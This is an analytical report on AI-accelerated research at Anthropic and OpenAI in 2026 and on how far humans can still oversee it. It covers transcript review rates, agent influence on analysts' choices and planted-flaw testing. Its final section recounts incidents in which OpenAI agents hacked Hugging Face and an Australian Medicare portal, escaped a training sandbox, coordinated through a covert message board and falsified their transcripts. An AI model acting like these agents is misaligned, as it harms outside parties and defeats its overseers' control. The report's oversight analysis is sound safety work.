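For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), METR spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. It had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, records of how training methods had improved, figures on computing power, and internal staff surveys, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

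The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking the other evidence into account, METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks has been about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

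METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It very tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). This implies a speed-up factor somewhat below two, because METR compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, not with the pace it would reach today without AI. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 and the speed-up factor would be 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The true factor could be higher, because AI already helped researchers somewhat in the earlier period.

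Anthropic's staff gave much larger estimates in informal internal Slack polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. Earlier in the year, METR had objected to an Anthropic survey because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

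The index may exaggerate how much models have improved at research, because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. And thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after it. A single jump would raise the year's average but give little reason to expect the next year to be as fast. The case for sustained acceleration therefore depends heavily on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

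It also depends on evidence that outsiders can't read. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow research down. The interviews left out particularly sensitive topics from the start, and Anthropic declined to provide relevant data in a few cases. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. His argument is plausible, but the redactions mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

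There are some reasons to rely on METR's assessment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from labs, although they give it free access to their models. METR's staff disagreed about parts of the assessment, and they published a wide range that reflects this. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and might have wanted to look fast, but its own published estimates were lower than METR's.

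Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true factor might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

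Newer system cards give estimates closer to METR's 1.9. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, as thezvi reports, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. All three numbers lie within METR's confidence interval, so they don't show that research sped up further during the autumn.

The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. iXBT reports that, by OpenAI's own version of the index, the company's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the periods overlap. OpenAI has also published its models' perplexity, a measure of pretraining based on how well they predict text they haven't seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees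 little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart, and then a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. But the test used little data, misses everything that happens after pretraining, and can't show how much of the improvement came from agents.

### Why a large speed-up leaves little time for people

Suppose that the steps people carry out take a share h of a project's original time, and agents do the rest k times faster. The speed-up is then

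1 / (h + (1−h)/k).

Suppose a project used to take 100 days, including 10 days of human review. If agents do the other 90 days of work 100 times faster, that work takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2 times. Even infinitely fast agents would only raise the speed-up to 10 times, because review would still take 10 days. To go 30 times faster, the lab must finish in 3.3 days, which leaves about 2.4 days for review.

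| Speed-up | Length of the project | Time left for people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 days | 49.1 days |
| 5 | 20 days | 19.1 days |
| 9.2 | 10.9 days | 10 days |
| 30 | 3.3 days | 2.4 days |
| 100 | 1 day | 0.1 days |

A twofold speedup, roughly what METR found, leaves people plenty of time for review. This is consistent with what Anthropic staff told METR, that research there advances mainly with AI's assistance and not through fully autonomous work. In this example, a lab can exceed about a ninefold speedup only by cutting review, which it will be tempted to do if a rival is close behind.

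The formula describes one project whose steps follow one another, but a lab with many projects can have agents work on one while people review another. If agents are only 10 times faster, they need nine days for their part, and a single project takes 19 days. A reviewer who alternates between two projects can finish one every 10 days, which is 10 times the original output. Running more projects at once can't raise output further unless the lab hires more reviewers, because each project still needs 10 days of review. Parallel work doesn't help if each project depends on the results of the last.

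Reviewing only a sample raises the limit. If people check a quarter of the work, review takes 2.5 days and the speed-up is 29, but the lab misses more faults, especially rare ones. If the work contains eight independent faults, a random quarter of it will include at least one 90% of the time, compared with 25% if there is only one fault. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that agents are often careless, but it would probably miss a single harmful change.

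Limits on computing power change the result more. Suppose 40 of the original 90 days went into training runs, which agents can't shorten. The project then takes 10 days for review, 40 for the runs and half a day for everything else, so it finishes only about twice as fast. Abolishing review would raise the speed-up to only about 2.5 times, and even that gain disappears if people can review work during the runs. A lab short of computing power therefore has much less reason to remove human review than a lab whose agents are waiting for approval.

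Computing power seems to be scarce. In August OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. OpenAI's September post shows that in the following week the computing power used for Astra-class training experiments fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed, so researchers evidently had other uses for it. However, METR saw no evidence that a lack of computing power for training or experiments would prevent further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. It wasn't confident of this, having changed its mind several times during the assessment.

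### How large the factor could become

Forecasters disagree about when agents could do all the research and how fast it would then go. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's automation figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Naam expects much slower progress because agents remain unreliable at real work. Past forecasts have also been too cautious. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

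The speed of research after full automation depends on how well extra labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Economists often describe this with an exponent. If the pace of research is proportional to labour raised to the power a, and a lab multiplies its research labour by 1,000 while its computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of 1,000 to the power a. That factor is about 8 if a is 0.3, 32 if a is 0.5 and 126 if a is 0.7. People who agree on how many agents a lab will have can still expect very different speed-ups. Those who think every improvement needs a fixed number of large experiments would expect an even smaller speed-up.

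There is also disagreement about whether the speed-up would lead to further speed-ups. Better models make better research agents, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to double some measure of capability, and each doubling triples the amount of research its agents do per month. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the next will take eight months and the one after that about five. If each takes four times as much, the next two will take 16 and about 21 months, even though the agents are better each time. METR observed no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and sees a significant risk of further acceleration, but it warns that it may be missing important bottlenecks.

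## Can people still review and decide at that speed?

A twofold speed-up leaves people enough time to review what agents do, but labs already hand most of the reviewing to other agents. People who check an agent's advice seem to follow it more than they realise, and some research is hard to check however much time the reviewer has.

### Doing the work, reviewing it and deciding about it

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from Apollo Research, uses "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of AI research from people to agents. It divides this research into work, review and decisions. The work includes writing code, preparing training data and scoring a model's answers during training. Review means watching agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their output. Decisions include which questions to research and whether to take steps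 that are very costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or deploying a new model. Handoff is complete when agents do all of this without human involvement.

Agents have taken over most of the work. By November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and more than 90% of the company's research was at AL3 or above, meaning AI does at least large chunks of it. But at AL3 people still direct the agents closely and put the pieces together, and OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they attempt alone. Pistillo and colleagues' conclusion that labs are close to handing off the work entirely therefore seems too strong.

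Agents usually review other agents' activity first, and people see a small selection of what the reviewing agents pass on. Agents also build many of the environments in which labs test new models, then summarise the results. A fault in an agent may therefore affect both the work and the evidence people use to review it.

People still make most of the decisions. They set the broad direction of research, and senior staff such as chief executives and chief scientists approve the major steps. This is likely because mistakes in these decisions are serious, and agents seem worse at choosing what to research than at writing code. Another likely reason is that major decisions are rare, so delegating them saves little time. But this reason gets weaker as agents finish the rest of the work faster and have to wait for people to decide.

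Labs may already feel this pressure. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. The company loses little if its computers can run other agents meanwhile, but the figure does show that work is queuing for people. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

Averages could hide more projects like that one. Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research. That could mean about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or every task in about a quarter of the projects. In the second case, some lines of research would already run with very little human involvement. Anthropic says that Claude isn't fully autonomous in any part of the research it measured. Pistillo and colleagues want labs to report separately any line of research in which agents lead every task.

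### Fifty transcripts a week

Pistillo and colleagues estimate how much of the agents' activity at Anthropic people review for safety. They combine the company's August 2026 risk report with a separate Anthropic post on the pace of AI development, which gives the rate at which automated monitors flag transcripts (records of what an agent did in one session). The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. Further software discards apparent false alarms and summarises the rest, and people read about 50.

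| | Transcripts per week | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50–100 million | 100% |
| Flagged by monitors | about 100,000 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Read by people | about 50 | 0.00005–0.0001% |

People thus read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 account that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions went to people for review.

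Reading only a tiny share of sessions isn't necessarily a problem, because most are probably harmless. It matters more whether the 50 transcripts people read are the most concerning ones. But if 200 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts show something seriously wrong, people will miss at least 150 of them. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review, so it is hard to know how well the 50 are chosen.

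To show how an incident could overwhelm reviewers, Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need 100 weeks to read them. But Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags in an ordinary week, and software disposes of nearly all of them. The example works only if the 5,000 get past the software, or if the incident gives staff a reason to stop trusting it. People may also be able to read more than 50 a week. If each transcript takes an hour, 20 people working full-time could read 5,000 in a little over six weeks. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but six weeks is still a long time if the agents keep running.

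These review rates leave out some human review, because the 50 transcripts don't include engineers reading an agent's code before using it. The rates also leave out agent activity that isn't monitored. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents and that there are simple ways to disable it.

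Some activity may never be recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped dangerous content from being blocked or logged. No reviewer received the flagged messages, and nobody could find them later without returning to the raw transcripts. These chats came from contractors, but a mistaken setting could also leave research agents' activity out of a review rate.

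A lab probably couldn't hire enough people to read everything its agents might write. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, assumes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, which comes to roughly a trillion tokens a day. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. A thousand researchers who did nothing but read, at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week, would get through about 100 million words a day, or roughly one ten-thousandth as much.

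The assumed speed is probably too high. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on a famous mathematics problem, generating 130 billion tokens. That is only 41 tokens per second per agent. At that rate, 10,000 agents produce about 300 times as much as the thousand researchers could read. The gap is much smaller than Lermen's, but still far too large to close by hiring.

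People therefore depend on summaries, and agents write most of them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined roughly 1,300 very long transcripts with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to MINT Lab's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the agents doing the analysis repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. The investigators noticed this, but a manager who receives only the summary probably wouldn't.

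### How far people follow their agents

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Anthropic researchers Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how independently experts judge an agent's proposal when they do read it. They published the paper on 27 October 2026, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the participants as 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, which means using data to work out what causes what. The analysts assessed a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme and recommended whether to expand it. Fifty of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent.

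Each analyst had to make four choices, each between two reasonable options. They had to choose whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of cost, which method of comparison to use, how to weight the data, and whether to estimate the effect for all farms or only for those in the programme. A coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to drop it if the evidence went against it. The analysts didn't know about the coin toss or the agent's instructions.

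The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% or so expected from the coin toss if the agent had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method and 81% for the coverage. Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued for anything changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. Asking reviewers to write down their own view first might therefore help less than hoped.

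Few of the analysts seemed to notice the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% used the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, but Obozrevatel adds that the agent had influenced them about as much as the others. A lab would probably learn little by asking its staff whether they made up their own minds.

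Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% figure when they argue that a decision signed by a human may not have been made by one. The experiment only partly supports this. Analysts lost little by going along with the agent because both options were reasonable, and they might have resisted a bad suggestion. The researchers had also deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, and UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* points out that the experiment covered only one task.

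The analysts' final recommendation, which most resembles a lab's decision to go ahead with something, depended less on the agent than their four earlier choices did. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference for the earlier choices was about 72 percentage points (86% minus 14%). With only 50 people, the 18-point difference in the final recommendation could easily be chance. By this stage the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to compare them with, which left less room for persuasion. But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced those results. Managers at a lab could apply a strict threshold to a safety test and still get the answer that their agents' earlier choices made likely.

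Six of the 11 analysts who worked without an agent made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used one. Those working alone also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. They are not a proper comparison group, because they chose to work alone and had less experience on average. The results therefore don't prove that agents prevent errors, but they are a reason not to assume that people would judge better without them.

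Researchers found similar effects well before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which estate agents received property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, but the agents largely denied it, unlike the students, who admitted it. In another experiment, 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without software that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Six readers is a small group, but the result suggests that expertise doesn't fully protect against these effects. Lermen adds that people who supervise a competent automated process tend to check less after the first few results turn out to be fine.

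### Research that nobody can check quickly

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lab could wrongly conclude that its next model is safe even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The paper calls a task crisp if experts can reliably agree on whether the answer is right, as with a mathematical proof, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though they may struggle to say how. The worrying ones are those that people systematically misjudge, because then even a careful reviewer can approve a bad answer.

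Alignment research has many such tasks. A lab can make a model better at programming by training it, measuring its score and trying again. But it can't safely test whether a very capable model would cause serious harm by giving it the opportunity. It has to study something else, such as the model's honesty in a test, and judge how much this reveals. In most sciences, later work exposes bad judgements. Physicists once widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and eventually gave up the idea when experiments went against it. But Bowkis and colleagues worry that a lab would discover its mistake only after deploying a misaligned model.

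One published result shows the difficulty on a small scale. Claude agents beat human researchers at an alignment task in experiments on small, freely available models. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, Anthropic then tried the best method on its own Claude Sonnet 4, and the improvement was only half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic could discover this failure by running the method on the larger model, but there may be no similar way to test what a model would do with much more power than it has ever had.

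Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes in fuzzy research to be harder to find than people's. If a lab trains agents on human approval, it removes only the errors that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would never think of. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under study that it is being tested.

Even if each result is correct, a lab can go wrong when it combines them. Suppose a new model has a 50% chance of being misaligned before any tests. An aligned model passes every test, and a misaligned one passes each test half the time. If the model passes ten independent tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls to about 0.1%. If all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model that passes one pass the rest, they provide no more evidence than a single test, and the probability is 33%. A lab that thinks there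 is only a 10% chance of such a flaw should still put the probability of misalignment at nearly 5%, about 50 times the figure for independent tests. Reading the ten reports more carefully won't help if the flaw is in an assumption that all the tests rely on and the reviewer also takes for granted.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect undetected errors but don't count them, so it is unclear how common they will be. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) is more hopeful. He thinks that if labs can safely automate some kinds of alignment research, they can do a huge amount of that research and use the results to automate the more conceptual kind. There has been some progress on the measurable part. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten known alignment failures, but warns that this may not carry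 over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, a step Carlsmith's plan depends on.

Capabilities research is usually easier to check than alignment research, so a lab that gives AI agents whatever work it can verify will tend to speed up capabilities more than alignment. Lermen sees this imbalance as a risk in itself, because the lab would need automated reviewers that are aligned.

### The comparison with managers

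An experienced manager might not be alarmed that people read one transcript in a million. The head of a company with 100,000 employees reads almost nothing that they write, yet few people would say she has lost control of the company. She has auditors examine samples, tests the products, rewards good work and dismisses people who cheat. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, she can do well without checking much if her subordinates mostly want what she wants.

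This is a good reply where bad work shows up in measurable results. If agents claim to have made training cheaper, the lab can check the bill. A lab also has some advantages over an ordinary employer. It can keep a full record of an agent's work, retrain the model that all the agent's copies run on, and give those copies the same task a thousand times to see whether they repeat a mistake.

But employees differ from each other much more than copies of one model do. Suppose every reviewer misses 20% of faults. If three reviewers err independently, all three miss a given fault 0.8% of the time. If they are copies with the same blind spots, the figure stays close to 20%. Human reviewers aren't fully independent either, because colleagues who trained at the same universities share some blind spots, but they are probably much closer to it than copies are.

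In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), researchers built agents to represent individual people on questions of energy policy, then gave the same questions to the people and their agents. The agents' answers varied much less. On one numerical question, the people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. The study compared preferences rather than errors, but the result suggests that giving copies different instructions doesn't make them as varied as the people they stand in for. Using agents to help organise the review raises a related problem, because Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* finds that models asked to design an evaluation favour their own model as the judge.

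Incentives also work differently for agents than for employees. An employee who hides a mistake may lose his job, and a colleague who dislikes what he is doing may report him. A lab can train agents to behave better, but training rewards what reviewers approve of, and reviewers approve of some bad work. A manager of employees also usually has more time to catch problems than someone overseeing agents. An audit every three months may be enough if people need months to do serious damage, but agents could do as much work in a few days.

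The comparison therefore supports sampling and testing for work with visible results, but much less for safety research. It also depends on the samples and tests catching problems, and a lab can measure how often they do.

### Planted flaws and the time to correction

Pistillo and colleagues propose that labs plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden weakness, among their agents' real activity. Labs would then measure the share of flaws that get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. American airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose correct results the regulator knows but the laboratory doesn't.

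The test should cover every step from the monitors to the people reviewing the flagged work, because the rates at each step multiply, as in Manheim and Homewood's measure. If monitors flag 80% of the planted flaws, the software passes on 90% of those, and people recognise 90% of what they receive, the lab misses about 35% of the flaws. A test of the people alone would show a miss rate of only 10%.

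Labs have begun to test the automated part of review. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent sessions to test monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may have an interest in promoting this method. No lab has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for them as future work.

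The test would have to be fairly large for a good score to be reliable. Even if reviewers catch all of 100 planted flaws, their true miss rate could be as high as 3%. Reviewers may also be more alert if they suspect a test, so the result probably overstates how well they normally do. A deeper limitation is that people can only plant flaws they recognize, so the test can't show whether reviewers would catch a mistaken assumption that everyone at the lab shares.

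Pistillo and colleagues would test decisions the same way, by mixing flawed proposals into those that managers must approve and counting how many of the flawed ones the managers reject. This would include cases in which following the agent is clearly wrong, which the 86% study lacked.

Their other main measure is the time from an agent's action to its correction. They divide this into the time until a monitor flags the action, until a person looks at it, and until someone fixes the problem. Separate figures are useful because each delay needs a different remedy. In one incident at OpenAI, most of the delay came after a person had started the review, so a faster alarm would have made little difference. Pistillo and colleagues infer from public documents that lab staff who receive an urgent alert have 30 minutes to either dismiss it as a false alarm or pause the activity. Other reviews take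 longer, and Anthropic says its reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. In a week, 100 agents running without a break do 16,800 hours of work, about as much as one person does in eight years.

A lab could improve its average time by flagging only obvious problems, so it should publish that average together with the miss rate. The time must also be measured from when the agent acts, because measuring from when somebody notices would leave out the period when the problem went undetected. A letter from the office of US Rep. Casar says that, by Anthropic's own account, one incident went undetected for roughly three months.

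## What happened when labs' agents exceeded their instructions in 2026?

Labs can plant flaws to help estimate how quickly they would catch their agents doing something wrong, but in 2026 several labs found out from real incidents. OpenAI has published the most detail about its incidents, and three are useful to compare: an attack on another company, a breach of an Australian government website, and a brief escape from a training run. In all three, OpenAI owned the agents and had the right to stop them.

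### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gives an agent software with a known weakness and asks it to retrieve hidden data as proof that it has broken in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from the internet and the company's other systems. OpenAI had therefore authorised hacking, but only of the assigned targets. The agents could also fetch software from an internal package store, and many shared one set of login details for it.

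*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this store to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Agents reached the internet through a flaw in the store, found login details that Hugging Face's users had left exposed online, and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its production server processes, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines.

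The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the weakness they were supposed to use couldn't be exploited. Within hours they had worked out what data to submit. But their written reasoning shows they expected the automated scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the data the wrong way. Their efforts to learn how the scorer worked led to the attack. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built a transcript check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

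OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the 1,200 were probably no more than 6% of the total. Even if there were 50,000 agents, a random sample of 50 transcripts would still have had about a 70% chance of including at least one from the message board. The reader would then have had to spot the relevant passage in an extremely long document. Agents had also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues assessed contained small falsified passages.

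OpenAI had several earlier chances to find out. In May, agents in training were leaving notes in the same store, after one of them couldn't get a file it needed. By 26 May some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

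A week later the agents used the store so heavily that it went out of service, and responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' login details and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and started a new message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't realised that the first board existed or why it mattered. Some OpenAI staff had known about it for weeks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on, while OpenAI's report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

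Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

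A separate break-in on 19 July, by agents in OpenAI's own research systems, alerted the company to the attack. While investigating the break-in, responders found Hugging Face login credentials in an outside account that agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack. It had also come across the name of OpenAI's package store, so it might eventually have traced the attack on its own.

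OpenAI then quickly stopped the tests, blocked ExploitGym from running and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Finding every copy of the model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with that family of models had been shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut it down too.

On 21 July, OpenAI told the public what had happened, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) mentions a US Senate investigation. The company also invited Wijk and colleagues to investigate. They spent six days on its premises, took no payment and found its staff very forthcoming. However, OpenAI chose the dates they could study, could redact non-public information, and excluded its own investigation, its planned fixes and the events in May from their scope. They therefore explain a lot about the agents but little about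 why people missed the warnings. They admit that not wanting to discourage other labs from inviting investigators influenced some judgement calls in drafting. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and assess the developer's planned fixes.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending on the internet when it hacked a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had asked it to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents that the Australian government released in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to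 make the Medicare portal's server run its commands. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it around 11 August, 54 days later, during a review of billions of past runs begun because of the Hugging Face attack. It told no one in Australia for another 30 days, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. Staff there got to the email about 36 hours later.

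The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. On 18 September, a Services Australia official wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach only the next day. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it, he said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but also promised to examine why government systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI deserves most of the blame for the delay, because 12 of the 13 weeks between the breach and the day Albanese's office heard of it had passed before OpenAI sent its email.

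Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. These reasons make a delay of a few days understandable, but not a delay of a month. OpenAI now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and Kwon said it had just told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

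The first official account was also incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister as saying that visits to three other government sites appeared "entirely normal". By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five federal and state government websites. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for more. OpenAI had this data all along but did not know what it contained. The government was then still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

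### The training run of 20 September

An agent in a training run had to find information about a person who had written a blog post, using clues from the post and biographical details. It could search a stored copy of the web but was not supposed to reach the live internet. When its search tool returned nothing relevant, the agent guessed that the task came from a public benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's data. It then found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the first answer was that Paris is the capital of France. The agent sent 18 more questions, and in four of them it asked for ways to reach more of the internet.

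OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement, five times the half-hour limit that Pistillo and colleagues infer for urgent alerts.

The incident did little harm, and OpenAI called it "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones. But it was the first since the company tightened its security after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said its training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour, but the penalty evidently wasn't enough to prevent it. The company published its account within a week and paused most work with its most capable models.

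The 15-minute alert may also make the monitoring look better than it was. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar means. The monitoring had underrated the seriousness of some of these cases. In some, it treated an agent's failure to get the information it sought as a sign that the agent had not got out of the sandbox, although the agent had contacted services outside it.

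### Where OpenAI's control failed

The times in the table count from the start of the attack on 11 July, the breach on 18 June and the first outside contact on 20 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hack assigned targets in a sandbox | Research medical spending online | Find information in a stored copy of the web |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | OpenAI's monitoring |
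| Time until OpenAI knew | 9 days | 54 days | About 15 minutes |
| Further time until it stopped the agents | Hours for the tests, 9 days for the last version of the model | Run presumably over | About 2.5 hours |
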